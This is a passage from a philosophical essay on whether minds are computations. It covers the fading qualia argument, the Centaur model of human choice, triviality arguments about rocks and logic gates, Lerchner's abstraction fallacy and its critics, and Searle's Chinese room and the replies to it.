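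Cao (2022), in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, gives a reason to expect few cases of that kind. The more demanding a job is, the fewer materials can do it. Many things could replace a neuron if it only had to fire or stay silent, but real neurons also respond to nitric oxide, a gas that spreads through brain tissue without passing through synapses, the usual junctions between neurons. ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy, also carries signals between them. Astrocytes, brain cells that are not neurons, help to regulate synapses, and in fruit flies they directly control startle responses. Because the same chemistry supplies the brain's energy and carries its signals, an engineer could not easily copy the signals without the chemistry. Cao argues that even a green duplicate of the brain is impossible in practice. The brain's greyish pink colour has no function,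 but there is probably no set of green materials that could do everything a brain does.

A natural reply is that not all of this detail matters to the mind. The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta, in a review that Cao quotes, compares the brain to a tornado, which keeps its shape while the air in it constantly changes. A person's beliefs likewise survive many small changes in their cells, so the organisation that matters may be coarser than the chemistry. Cao isn't convinced that there is a coarser level of organisation that other materials could share, but is "agnostic, or even optimistic" about whether they could have very specific capacities in restricted conditions, where fewer of the brain's properties matter. According to Colombo, the computational theory of mind entails that different physical systems can have the same kind of mental state, so doubts about that possibility are also doubts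 about the theory.

If Putnam's argument is sound, a creature can have thoughts and pains without having human neurons. But all the actual examples are living animals, so the argument gives little direct support for the possibility of minds in silicon. It also can't be used to determine which systems have experiences, because one of its premises is that octopuses feel pain.

### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

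In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, the philosopher David Chalmers (1995) defends a principle he calls organizational invariance: if two systems have the same functional organisation at a fine enough grain, they have the same kind of experiences. A description of a system's functional organisation lists its parts, the states each part can be in, and how each part's next state depends on the other parts and on the inputs. It doesn't matter what the parts are made of, so the principle covers silicon systems as well as brains. The grain is fine enough if it determines everything the system is disposed to do, and Chalmers thinks that for a brain the level of neurons is probably sufficient.

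He begins by supposing the principle is false. Then there could be a being, Robot, with the same organisation as Chalmers but with silicon chips in place of neurons and no experience at all. He then imagines a series of operations that turn Chalmers into Robot. Surgeons first replace one neuron with a chip that does exactly the same job. Tiny converters turn the electrical and chemical signals that reach the chip into digital ones, and turn its results back. Next the surgeons replace a neighbouring neuron, and since the two chips can communicate digitally, they remove the converters between them. They go on until no neurons are left. The organisation stays the same throughout, so the patient's behaviour never changes.

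The argument then runs:

1. If Robot has no experience, then experience either stops suddenly somewhere in the series or fades gradually.
2. If it stops suddenly, replacing a single neuron can wipe out a whole field of experience, and putting the neuron back can restore it. No known law of nature has a gap like that.
3. If it fades, there is someone in the middle of the series, whom Chalmers calls Joe, with faint experiences and a firm belief that they are vivid.
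4. It is very unlikely that a rational, attentive person with nothing wrong with their reasoning could be so mistaken.
5. So Robot probably has experiences as rich as Chalmers's own.

Chalmers imagines Joe at a basketball game. Joe exclaims about the bright red and yellow uniforms but sees only a tepid pink. He complains about the noise and his throbbing headache but hears only a distant rumble and feels only the mildest twinge.

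For experience to disappear unnoticed in this way, people's judgments about their experience would have to stop matching it. Joe might be sincerely wrong about nearly everything he feels, or he might know the truth but be unable to act on it, as John Searle suggested. In Searle's example, the patient wants to cry out that he is going blind but hears his own voice say that he sees a red object. Chalmers replies that no part of Joe could be having this horrified thought, because his remaining neurons are doing just what they did before, and Searle would hardly say that the chips are doing the thinking. Some real patients deny that they are blind, but Chalmers says that their reasoning is impaired and Joe's is not.

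This leaves open whether Robot might see blue where Chalmers sees red, because someone partway between them would not have to be wrong about how vivid or varied their colours are. Chalmers addresses that possibility with a second thought experiment. If the series leads from red to blue, it must include two systems that differ in no more than a tenth of their parts but have noticeably different experiences, since ten unnoticeable steps could not get from red to blue. Chalmers imagines surgeons installing the silicon version of that tenth in the first person's head as a backup, with a switch. When they flip the switch, an apple he is looking at turns from red to blue in his experience. He never notices a change, even if they flip it back and forth while he stares at the apple, because his organisation is the same in both positions. Chalmers finds this even harder to believe than Joe's case.

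One objection is that Joe's testimony is no better evidence than Robot's. Anyone who thinks Robot has no experience already holds that a being can say "I see bright red" for purely functional reasons, and Joe says it for the same reasons. Chalmers answers that if Robot has no experience, there is nobody to be mistaken, whereas Joe is conscious and rational, and such beings are generally right about what they feel. But that generalisation is based only on beings with brains made of neurons, and part of what the critic doubts is whether it also holds for a half-silicon brain. The argument therefore makes it harder to deny that Robot has experience, but it doesn't refute the denial. Chalmers himself claims only that his conclusion is plausible, not that he has proved it.

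A different objection is that nobody could make the chip. If neurons do everything Cao describes, a substitute has to detect diffusing gases, respond to dozens of chemicals and alter its own connections, all as quickly as a neuron and in the same space. Perhaps only living tissue can do that. Parra (2025), in *It's time to say goodbye to "functionally equivalent artificial neurons"*, reports that this thought experiment used to be a main reason he cared about digital consciousness. He has given it up, and borrows the phrase "cartoon neurons" for the simple switches people imagine in the swap. Colombo reports that devices connected to the brain have restored movement, perception and speech to some patients. However, such a device only has to supply useful signals and doesn't have to match each neuron it stands in for.

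Chalmers replies that if silicon cannot do a neuron's job, then no silicon system has a brain's organisation, so the principle does not apply to silicon. Mogensen, in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, likewise points out that the principle is consistent with the laws of nature allowing only neurons, glia and similar materials to have the organisation that consciousness requires. This reply defends the principle, but anyone who wants to use the principle to predict conscious computers still has to show that a computer can have the right organisation.

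If the argument is sound, it establishes that systems with the same organisation have the same experiences. It doesn't establish that experience is nothing more than organisation, and Chalmers says it is compatible with some forms of dualism. It is also no evidence that machines can match human ability, because the thought experiment assumes that the chips work perfectly.

### Models that predict what people choose

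Colombo says that the computational theory draws support from the success of artificial systems at learning, reasoning and language, and from how fruitful computational models have been in psychology and neuroscience. The success of artificial systems shows that computation is enough for certain tasks, but people might do the same tasks in another way. The models from psychology and neuroscience are better evidence. The argument is that they explain many mental capacities better than rival accounts do, and that when a theory explains something that well, the processes it describes are probably real. If so, people probably carry out computations of roughly the kind the models describe.

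Models of learning from reward show what such an explanation looks like. Suppose a gambler expects a slot machine to pay *V* points and it pays *r*. In a simple model, the new expectation is

*V* + *α*(*r* − *V*),

where *r* − *V* is the error in the prediction and *α* is the learner's speed of learning. With *α* = 0.2, someone who expects 5 points and gets 10 will expect 6 next time. If the machine then pays nothing, the expectation drops to 4.8.

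Psychologists can also use people's choices to tell different procedures apart. In the two-step task, players take one of two spaceships to one of two planets and look for treasure. Each ship usually flies to its own planet but sometimes lands on the other. Suppose a player takes ship V, lands on the planet that ship F usually visits, and finds treasure. A player who repeats whichever choice led to treasure will take V again, while one who uses knowledge of where each ship usually flies will take F. Over many rounds, some people behave in the first way, some in the second, and some mix the two.

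The learning model predicts people's choices, but it also implies that something in the learner keeps track of the error *r* − *V*, which researchers can look for. In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague argued that certain dopamine neurons in monkeys behave this way, firing more when a reward is better than expected and less when it is worse. Someone might object that astronomers predict the planets by calculation, and nobody infers that the planets calculate. The cases differ because nothing in a planet keeps track of the astronomer's equations.

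A trained neural network that predicts people's behaviour is a different sort of evidence, because nobody wrote a theory of the mind into it. A recent example is Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues describe in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025). They started with Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, and trained it further on written records of 160 psychological experiments, in which 60,092 people made 10,681,650 choices. They left the original model unchanged and added a set of adjustable numbers equal to 0.15 percent of its size. They adjusted these numbers only to improve Centaur's predictions of the participants' choices, not its predictions of the instructions. Training took about five days on a single processor.

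The main test used the 10 percent of participants held back from training. A standard score measures how much probability a model gave to each person's actual choice, and lower is better. Centaur scored 0.44 (a typical probability of roughly 64 percent), the original Llama 0.58 (56 percent), and specialised psychological models 0.56 (57 percent). Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one of the experiments compared.

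Binz and his colleagues also tested Centaur on experiments unlike those in its training data. One replaced the spaceships in the two-step task with magic carpets. Another used three slot machines, while the training data had games with two machines or with more than three. A third tested logical reasoning, which the team had deliberately left out of the training data. Centaur predicted people's choices better than Llama did in all three. In a further test, it predicted moves in economic games and was right about human players 64 percent of the time but about artificial ones only 35 percent of the time. People had also been worse at predicting the artificial players. The extra training slightly improved the match between the model's internal activity and brain scans of five people reading sentences. This improvement was statistically significant when the team pooled all the network's layers,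 but not for any single layer.

Critics say that none of this makes Centaur a model of the mind. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls it a step towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition, since it proposes no mechanism of thought and could probably fit any data with enough statistical regularity, human or not. Centaur's failure with artificial players does not answer this objection, because the model was trained on human data. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) objects that a test of outputs cannot distinguish a thinking system from an unthinking one, and that Centaur's proponents assume functionalism without defending it. O'Grady (2025) reports, in *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind. Others are skeptical*, that several cognitive scientists doubt that Centaur works as people do or that its results would generalise. Live Science later covered a newer study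 suggesting that Centaur was mostly good at memorising patterns. One researcher warned there that without tougher tests people might "prematurely conclude that a unified model can already capture human cognition".

The tests on new tasks count against the idea that Centaur only memorised its training data, though Llama's original training data may have included descriptions of similar experiments. The objection about mechanism is harder to answer. Ben and Carla from the multiplication example get the same products by different methods, so a program that predicts Ben's answers need not multiply as he does. Centaur's success proves that a computer program can capture regularities in human choices, but not that a computation produced those choices.

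Binz and his colleagues have a way to get from prediction to explanation. In one experiment, people chose between two products after seeing ratings from four experts, some more reliable than others. The team prompted another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to describe how people decided. Its output was a possible rule, that people pick the product with more positive ratings and, in a tie, follow the best expert. As a formal model, this rule predicted choices much less well than Centaur, scoring 181.7 against 72.5, where lower is better. The team then used Centaur only as a guide to what the rule left unexplained, by looking at the choices that Centaur got right and the rule got wrong. In those cases people had chosen the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. When the team replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of its two parts, the score fell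 to 71.7, about as good as Centaur's. A psychologist can read the new rule and design an experiment that might refute it. This is real, if modest, evidence of the kind the argument from explanation relies on.

If the argument from explanation is sound, it supports the claim that human thought is computational, at least for capacities that researchers have modelled well. Binz's data come largely from learning and decision-making. The argument doesn't show that conscious experience is computational, because the formula for learning from reward makes the same predictions whether or not winning feels good.

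### From the laws of physics to the brain

The last argument requires no psychology at all:

1. The brain is a physical system.
2. A Turing machine can simulate any physical system as accurately as desired.
3. So a Turing machine can simulate the brain.
4. A good enough simulation of the brain does whatever the brain does.
5. So a computer can do whatever the brain does.

The second premise is the physical Church–Turing thesis. Citing the original Church–Turing thesis instead is what Piccinini calls the Church–Turing fallacy. The original thesis covers tasks for which we have a step-by-step procedure, such as long division. We could apply it to face recognition only if we already knew that the brain recognises faces by such a procedure, which is what the argument was meant to show.

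Using the physical thesis avoids the fallacy, but that thesis is an unproved claim about nature. Chandaria and colleagues report that the mainstream view treats the brain as a system that standard numerical methods could in principle simulate, while a minority, including the physicist Roger Penrose, think consciousness depends on physics that no computer can reproduce. The argument doesn't need the thesis to hold for all of nature. It would be enough if the brain's relevant processes were computable, which is the first of the three conditions that Chandaria and colleagues set out.

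A simulation of a brain can have a person's abilities without matching their every word, provided that it says things the person might equally well have said. Predicting their exact words might be hard even if the brain is computable, because a small rounding error could grow until the simulation and the person were saying different things, just as two weather forecasts drift apart when their starting data differ slightly.

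The second condition is that the simulation be tractable. Cao remarks that simulating a single interaction between two proteins for less than a millisecond takes an enormous amount of computing, so simulating a whole brain in that much detail might be physically impossible in the time and space available. No one knows how much detail the simulation would need.

The third condition is that the simulation preserve whatever organisation mental states depend on, and the fourth premise can fail here. A simulated hurricane doesn't make anything wet, but a simulated calculator really adds. Chandaria and colleagues explain the difference by saying that a hurricane is essentially water and energy, which the simulation leaves out, while calculating is essentially a series of abstract steps, which it keeps. Critics of the computational view assume that a mind is like the hurricane, and defenders assume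 that it is like the calculator. The physics argument gives no reason to prefer either assumption, so it cannot establish that a simulated brain would think or feel.

The argument gives stronger support to the claim that computers could match human abilities. If someone connected a simulation of a doctor's brain to a loudspeaker and asked it for a diagnosis, the patient would get equally good advice whether or not the simulation was thinking. The simulation only has to reproduce the brain's outputs, so the first two conditions are enough. Even if the second condition failed, that would not rule out capable machines, since a computer might match a doctor without simulating her brain.

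## Whether computing is a fact about a physical system or a way of describing it

Anyone who says a brain and a chip run the same algorithm assumes there is a fact about which algorithms a physical thing runs. Some philosophers deny that there is such a fact. An abacus adds only because people let its beads stand for numbers, and these philosophers think a brain also computes only in the sense that someone can describe it as computing. If they are right, Harari isn't stating a definite fact about organisms when he claims that they are algorithms.

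### A rock that runs a program

Suppose a rock is lying in the sun. At noon it is in some exact physical state, *p*<sub>1</sub>. An hour later it is slightly warmer and in state *p*<sub>2</sub>, and after that it passes through *p*<sub>3</sub> and *p*<sub>4</sub>. Now take a program that alternates between two states, A and B. If we label *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>3</sub> "A", and *p*<sub>2</sub> and *p*<sub>4</sub> "B", the rock goes through A, B, A, B, as the program requires.

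Nothing in the rock favours these labels over others. Each of the four states can be labelled A or B, so the rock can match any four-step sequence of As and Bs.

In 1988 Putnam, by then a critic of functionalism, offered a general proof of this kind. He argued that every ordinary physical system implements every finite automaton, meaning any device that a finite machine table can describe. Miłkowski (2013) explains the idea in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind*. If the automaton runs for a thousand steps, we can use a clock to divide an afternoon into a thousand intervals and treat the rock's condition in each interval as a separate state. If the automaton is in state A at steps 1, 7 and 512, we define "A" as being in the first, seventh or 512th condition. When we do the same for its other states, the rock goes through all of them in the right order.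 The proof extends easily to Turing machines.

Putnam concluded that functionalism, if true, would imply behaviourism. Functionalists deny that Block's table machine has a mind because it has the wrong inner organisation. But if every object has every inner organisation under some labelling, the table machine has the right one too. The only remaining grounds for denying it a mind would be its inputs and outputs, and those are as good as Aunt Bubbles's.

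John Searle argued in 1992 that a physical object is a digital computer only because someone assigns 0s and 1s to it. For any program and any sufficiently complex object, he said, there is a description under which the object runs the program, so even an ordinary wall would be a computer. Mark Bishop applies this idea to consciousness in an argument he calls "Dancing with Pixies". If the right computation is enough for consciousness, and rocks perform every computation, then rocks are conscious. Bishop finds this absurd and concludes that computation is not enough for consciousness.

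These are called triviality arguments because, if they are sound, it is trivially true that a given system computes. "Organisms are algorithms" would then be true, but the same would be true of gravel, and we could learn nothing from it about what organisms or machines can do.

A rock is obviously different from a calculator, though. Someone who wants to multiply 17 by 6 can label the rock's last state "102" only if they already know the answer, whereas a calculator gives the answer to people who don't know it. Philosophers have tried to explain this difference.

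### What the rock would have done

Chalmers answers, in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996), that a program also specifies what would happen in cases that never arise. A coin unlocks the turnstile, and a push locks it again. If the turnstile gets a coin, then a push, then another coin, someone can label the rock's states to match. But if the first visitor had pushed without paying, the turnstile would have stayed locked. To implement the turnstile's rules, the rock would need states that respond to something in the way the turnstile responds to coins and pushes. We could count a tap as a coin and a kick as a push, but the labels cover only the states that actually occurred, so we can't learn from them what a kick at noon would have done.

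Chalmers grants that Putnam's argument can be partly repaired. If the rock contains a clock and a dial with two positions, we can use the original labels for the A-B program when the dial is at 1 and swap them when it is at 2, so that the sequence is B, A, B, A. Then if the system had started in B, it would have gone to A next. The labels now cover a start that never happened, but the rock still matches the program only because of how we chose the labels.

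He therefore proposes a stricter definition, which also requires the mapping to match each part of the program's state to a separate part of the system. For example, a program that counts in binary goes through 00, 01, 10 and 11, and the left digit changes whenever the right digit is 1. To implement this program, a machine needs a separate part for each digit, and the parts have to affect each other as the program specifies. If an engineer flipped the right-hand part from 0 to 1, the left-hand part would change at the next step. The rock with a dial has labels only for its condition as a whole. No part of it corresponds to the left digit, so it does not run the counting program.

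Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, add that the states in the mapping must be the system's own. An observer might invent a code that works for every input, even though the groups of physical states it picks out make no difference, as groups, to how the system behaves. Kanai and Ma would say that the system implements the computation, but not in the sense that could matter for consciousness.

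Even under these requirements, a rock that just lies there might implement a program with a single state. Miłkowski points out that on a causal account like Chalmers's, every causal system fits at least one computational description. This is compatible with the view that minds are algorithms, because on that view only certain complicated computations are minds. Miłkowski finds the question of where a system ends more awkward. The factory that made a computer's chips is among the causes of what the computer does. It would be absurd to include the factory in the computation, but the causal account gives no explicit reason to leave it out.

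### Functions and meanings

On Piccinini's stricter mechanistic account, a physical system computes only if it is a mechanism whose function is to compute, meaning that its organised parts manipulate some physical property according to a rule. A cash register has this function but a rock does not, so a rock computes nothing, not even the program with one state.

Scientists have to find out whether the brain computes. Colombo explains that, on this account, if the brain computes, one of its biological functions is to manipulate properties of nerve impulses, such as their rate or timing, by a step-by-step procedure. The brain could turn out not to have this function, so the claim that it computes is not trivial.

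Oron Shagrir defends a semantic account, on which a system's computational states depend on what they represent. The rock's temperature does not represent a digit or anything else, so the rock doesn't compute. If the brain contained no representations, it would not compute either. Miłkowski doubts that this helps against Searle. If a computer's states have meaning only because people assign it, people could assign meaning to a wall too. To exclude the wall, the account needs states that have meaning without anyone assigning it. For example, a pattern in a rat's brain might represent the rat's location because the rat uses it to find its way home. Miłkowski also objects that a logic gate, a basic component of a chip, seems to compute without representing anything.

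Logic gates are a harder case than rocks, because a gate responds reliably to every possible input. Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, use an example they published with several colleagues in 2013. The first three columns of this table describe a gate's physical behaviour, and the last two show what it computes under two ways of reading the voltages.

| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output | If 5 V means "true" | If 0 V means "true" |
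|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 V | 0 V | 0 V | false AND false = false | true OR true = true |
| 0 V | 5 V | 0 V | false AND true = false | true OR false = true |
| 5 V | 0 V | 0 V | true AND false = false | false OR true = true |
| 5 V | 5 V | 5 V | true AND true = true | false OR false = false |

The same gate computes AND under one reading of its voltages and OR under the other, and the voltages don't determine which reading is correct. Bishop and Nasuto grant that more complex devices allow fewer consistent readings, but say that what a device computes always depends partly on the reading.

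On a semantic account, the gate computes AND if 5 volts represents truth. A functionalist can also reply that the choice of reading doesn't matter, because on either one the output is 5 volts only when both inputs are. If a machine built from such gates were in pain, swapping "true" and "false" in its manual would not relieve the pain. But the pattern of causes, which both readings describe, could matter to a mind. This reply requires algorithmic functionalism to be a claim about causal organisation, not about which logical function has which name.

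### Lerchner's mapmaker

Alexander Lerchner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, revived the objection in March 2026 with a paper that had 28,304 downloads within six weeks, according to PPC Land's *Google DeepMind researcher argues AI can never be conscious* (2026). He says his findings do not reflect his employer's views.

Lerchner (2026), in *The Abstraction Fallacy*, begins with the standard definition of implementation. A machine goes from physical state *p* to *p*′, while a program goes from abstract state *A* to *A*′. The machine implements the program if there is a mapping *f* such that

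*f*(*p*) = *A* and *f*(*p*′) = *A*′.

Lerchner then says that *A* is a concept, and that concepts exist only in beings who have formed them from experience, as a person forms the concept of red by seeing red things. The mapping *f* is an association that such a being, whom he calls the mapmaker, makes between the concept and a physical token. He concludes that computation requires a conscious mapmaker, so it cannot be what produces consciousness in the first place. In his view, anyone who thinks it could commits the abstraction fallacy, which is mistaking a description of a process for the process itself.

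Lerchner accepts that a transistor settles at 5 volts regardless of anyone's concepts, and calls this discretisation. But he thinks that treating a range of voltages as one symbol requires a further step, alphabetisation, which only a mapmaker can perform. A change from 2.0 to 2.1 volts is a real physical event, yet the computational description ignores it. He also imagines a device that steps through a fixed series of voltages. Depending on the key used to interpret it, the series could stand for a melody, the same melody backwards or a stream of stock prices. He directs this example at Piccinini, since the device is a genuine mechanism, but that doesn't determine what it computes.

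Sensors and motors don't help, in his view. A robot's thermometer turns heat into a voltage, and a converter that engineers have calibrated turns the voltage into a number, so the program still works only on symbols that a mapmaker has defined.

The melody example has the same weakness as the rock, because it covers only a single run. A music player and a stock ticker might produce the same voltages for a minute, but they would respond differently if someone pressed a button or sold some shares. The voltage example is also unconvincing. If the next transistor responds in the same way to 2.0 and 2.1 volts, the difference has no effect on the circuit, whether or not an engineer has decided to ignore it. And functionalists use *A* to mean a position in a pattern of causes, not a concept in someone's head. That position could exist before anyone had a concept of it.

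Lerchner also argues that the meaning of a symbol has no effect on what a computer does. A logic gate switches because a voltage crosses a threshold, he says, not because it hurts. But a neuron also fires because a voltage crosses a threshold. Lerchner doesn't conclude that pain has no effect on what people do, because he thinks a person's pain consists in physical activity. A functionalist can say the same about a computation in a chip. Lerchner would answer that the chip's activity is of the wrong physical kind, but this is a claim about which physical processes produce experience, and the argument about mapmakers doesn't establish it.

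### Labels that can't be wrong and choices that can

In June 2026, Ma and Kanai published a reply, *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*. They accept that symbols depend on an observer, and that any theory that makes consciousness depend on such symbols fails. But they deny that all computational organisation depends on an observer. Kanai, whom Bishop and Nasuto quote, says that a mechanism, unlike a map, does not need a mapmaker.

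Their main argument is that parts of a computational description other than its labels can be wrong about a system. A label, such as "1" for 5 volts, predicts nothing. But the description may also say that two voltages have the same effect on the next component, which an engineer can test by setting each voltage in turn. If the component responds differently, the description is false.

Ma and Kanai propose two conditions for any computational property that might matter to consciousness. Renaming the system's variables must not change the property, and the property must consist in an organisation of parts that constrain one another, which shows in how the system responds to interference. Their example is a Hopfield network, a set of simple connected units that stores patterns and settles into one of them. If an experimenter disturbs one unit slightly, the network corrects the error. A large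 enough disturbance sends it to a different stored pattern. A lookup table could give the same outputs for the same inputs, but interfering with its inner states would reveal none of this structure. The labelled rock fails for the same reason, since warming it a little at one o'clock would not make it correct itself or move to another state of the program.

The reply has limits, which Ma and Kanai acknowledge. The system determines the rest only after a scientist has chosen where it ends, which variables to measure and which interventions to consider. Theories also have different rules for picking the right level of detail. Such choices are normal in science, and bad ones lead to failed predictions, but more than one good choice may fit the data. Ma and Kanai don't claim that any computer is conscious. They say that a standard chatbot, which keeps little internal activity from one session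 to the next, fails their second condition at that timescale, however complex its processing of each word.

### Bishop and Nasuto on mechanisms

Bishop and Nasuto defend Lerchner against mechanistic accounts and against an earlier statement of Kanai's position. They argue that if a brain and a chip can perform the same computation, the computation is not identical to either. It is a type that both belong to, and types are abstract. Requiring the members to be real mechanisms narrows the type but leaves it abstract, and someone still has to decide what belongs to it.

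This argument proves too much, because it applies equally to storms. They are also a type, and meteorologists decide what counts as one, but whatever they decide, a storm can still blow the roof off a house. The argument also applies to Bishop and Nasuto's own proposal, that consciousness depends on the way living things maintain themselves through metabolism. Bacteria and people both metabolise, so metabolism is a type too. Bishop and Nasuto answer in part that each instance of consciousness is identical to a particular physical process. But a functionalist can say the same of each instance of a computation.

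Bishop and Nasuto also consider whether evolution could settle what a brain computes. Miłkowski's version of the mechanistic account relies on natural selection to give brain mechanisms their functions. They reply that selection favours mechanisms that help an animal survive, and that the same useful mechanism can fit several computational descriptions, just as the gate fits both AND and OR. This is a fair objection to the idea that every mechanism has exactly one correct program, but not to the view that minds depend on the causal pattern the descriptions share.

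Their better objection to Kanai is that two systems could share a causal pattern and still differ in what they are made of and whether they keep themselves alive. Consciousness may require metabolism, in which case the pattern is not enough. But that is a hypothesis about what consciousness needs, and it would be just as plausible if computing were an entirely objective fact about chips.

Even if computation is only a description, computers might still have minds. A computer is also a physical object, and Lerchner allows that an artificial system could be conscious because of its physical constitution. The philosopher Ron Chrisley makes a related point with a racing car. Driving a McLaren isn't enough to win a Grand Prix, but that doesn't mean a McLaren can't win, or that the car contributes nothing. Computation might likewise be part of what makes some system conscious. Bishop and Nasuto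 reply that the physical processes would produce the consciousness by themselves, and that calling them computation would add nothing.

### What a computer does under any description

That reply also makes the dispute less relevant to predictions about machines. If physical processes alone cause a computer's effects on the world, those effects don't depend on whether computation is real. A printer produces the same invoice whether 5 volts means "true", "false" or nothing. If someone connects Lerchner's device to a loudspeaker, everyone hears the same sounds, even if one listener reads the voltages as stock prices.

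Bishop gives the example of a chess program that controls a strip of coloured lights in an art installation. He argues that there is no fact about what the program is doing apart from how people use it. He may be right, but the program will still beat the same opponents if someone reconnects it to a chessboard. Lerchner accepts this consequence. He expects highly capable artificial general intelligence to be a "highly sophisticated, non-sentient tool", so on his view machines may do the work without having minds.

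Bishop and Nasuto disagree. They accept that language models can reason, translate and summarise, but conclude that computation alone can never reproduce human intelligence across all areas of life. This conclusion needs an extra premise, that consciousness has physical effects which no computation could reproduce. They cite several theories of how it might have such effects, including Penrose's, but claim only that such effects are possible. If the premise were true, there might be some human abilities that no computer could have. But it is a claim about what happens in brains, and the fact that a gate can be read as AND or as OR is no evidence for it.

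## Objections from understanding, experience and life

Some critics of the algorithmic view grant that a machine might behave exactly as a person does, but deny that this would give it a mind. Unlike Bishop and Nasuto, they don't rely on consciousness having physical effects that no computation could reproduce. If they are right, algorithmic functionalism is false, but that doesn't settle whether machines must lack any ability that an employer would pay for.

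### The Chinese room

In the 1970s Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burnt, and he storms out without paying. If asked whether he ate the hamburger, most people infer that he didn't. Schank's programs could answer such questions too, because they contained "scripts", stored descriptions of what normally happens in places like restaurants. Some researchers said the programs understood the stories.

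Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, replied by imagining that he did the computer's job himself. He knows no Chinese. He sits in a locked room with batches of Chinese writing and an English rule book for matching characters by shape alone and handing out others in response. Unknown to him, the people outside call one batch a script, another a story and another the questions, and they call the rule book a program. In time his answers become indistinguishable from a native speaker's. The people outside also send him stories in English, and he answers questions about those equally well, but the English stories are the only ones he understands at all.

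His target is what he calls strong AI, the claim that a suitably programmed computer literally understands things and has other mental states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* summarises his reasoning along these lines:

1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese such that anything that runs it thereby comes to understand Chinese.
2. Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese.
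3. So strong AI is false.

Functionalists can deny that Block's table machine is intelligent because it has the wrong inner organisation. They can't give that reply to Searle's Chinese room argument, because Searle imagines himself following whatever program they choose.

He later gave a more general argument. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* reports the 1990 version, which starts from three axioms:

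1. Programs are formal, meaning that they specify operations on symbols by shape alone (syntax).
2. Minds have contents, meaning that thoughts are about things (semantics).
3. Syntax by itself neither constitutes semantics nor is enough to produce it.
4. So programs neither constitute minds nor are enough to produce them.

Searle's Chinese room is meant to show that syntax isn't enough for semantics. Chalmers has parodied this argument: recipes are syntactic, syntax is not enough for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so carrying out a recipe is not enough to make a cake. A program does nothing until it is run, but a computer running it is a physical system with effects of its own. Searle had an answer to this in 1980. If the physical effects of one particular machine produced the understanding, then the program didn't, because the same program could run on something that lacked those effects.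 But this assumes that something could run the program and understand nothing, so Searle's answer depends on whether the room is such a case.

### Who would understand the Chinese?

The most common objection to Searle's argument is the systems reply. According to this reply, the man in the room is only a part, like the processor in a computer, and the whole system of man, rule book, notes and stored symbols understands Chinese. Searle answers that he could memorise the rules and the symbols, do all the work in his head and leave the room. He would contain the entire system and still not know which character means "hamburger". Since the system would be part of him, he says, it couldn't understand anything that he doesn't.

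That last step is doubtful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Jack Copeland's point that modules in our brains solve tensor equations so that we can catch cricket balls, although most of us couldn't solve one. So part of a person may be able to do something the person can't. Block and David Cole compare Searle, once he has memorised the program, to someone with multiple personalities. If a visitor asks him in Chinese what he had for breakfast or what he thinks of Mao, the answers will depend on the program and its database, not on Searle's own life or opinions. If anyone understands the questions, it is someone other than Searle, so his ignorance of Chinese isn't evidence either way. Philosophers call this the virtual mind reply.

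Searle considered a version of the virtual mind reply. He says that the English-speaking part of him knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese part knows only that one squiggle follows another. But this describes what he would notice while following the rules, and his critics are talking about a different mind. He has a stronger objection, which is that they have no independent reason to believe this mind exists. They point to the right inputs, the right outputs and a program in between, and he replies that his stomach also runs programs under some description. The stomach is a poor comparison, for the reason Chalmers gave about the rock. Still, the virtual mind reply shows only that the room might contain understanding. To conclude that it does, a defender needs another argument, such as the one from psychology or the one from neuron replacement.

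According to the robot reply, a computer shut in a room can't know what a hamburger is, but a computer that controlled a robot with cameras and arms could learn, as a child does, by seeing and handling things. Searle responds by imagining himself inside the robot. Some of the symbols he receives now come from a camera, and some of those he hands out move the robot's legs, but he doesn't know this and is still only matching shapes. He also points out that anyone who makes this reply has conceded that manipulating symbols is not enough by itself for understanding.

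This is a serious concession for people who think that the program alone makes the mind. It is less serious for other functionalists, because the causal role of a belief can include its causes in the outside world, just as Lewis's role for pain included injury. Jerry Fodor accepted the concession but attacked the rest of the answer. He argued that a man sitting in the robot's head may be the wrong sort of link between symbols and hamburgers, but that this doesn't show every link is wrong.

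The program could instead copy the firing of every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle replaces the symbols with water pipes, with one connection for each synapse, and the man follows instructions for opening and closing valves until the answer comes out. Searle says that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that readers of the original story could rely on Searle's knowledge that he didn't understand Chinese, but now they have to find it obvious that plumbing can't understand anything. The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland agree that the original room doesn't understand Chinese, but they distrust judgments based on what seems obvious. They imagine someone who waves a magnet in a dark room, sees no light and concludes that light can't consist of electromagnetic waves. The psychologist Steven Pinker adds that the magnet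 does produce waves, but they are too slow for us to see, and that understanding might likewise be hard to recognise in a system that takes years to answer.

Searle denies that running a program is enough for understanding. He accepts that machines can think, since he regards brains as machines, and he allows that an artificial device with the same causal powers as a brain would think too. He considers it an empirical question whether chemicals other than the brain's could supply those powers, like the question of whether photosynthesis could work without chlorophyll.

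Searle doesn't deny computers any ability, since he stipulates that the Chinese room answers as well as a native speaker. Someone might object that a system without understanding is bound to make mistakes in unusual cases. Existing machines may well make such mistakes, but the evidence for this has to come from the machines, because the room makes none. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy goes further and suggests that if a system used language as proficiently as people in every context, "real" understanding would be undetectable and would add nothing to the purposes for which we use language.

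### A billion people with radios

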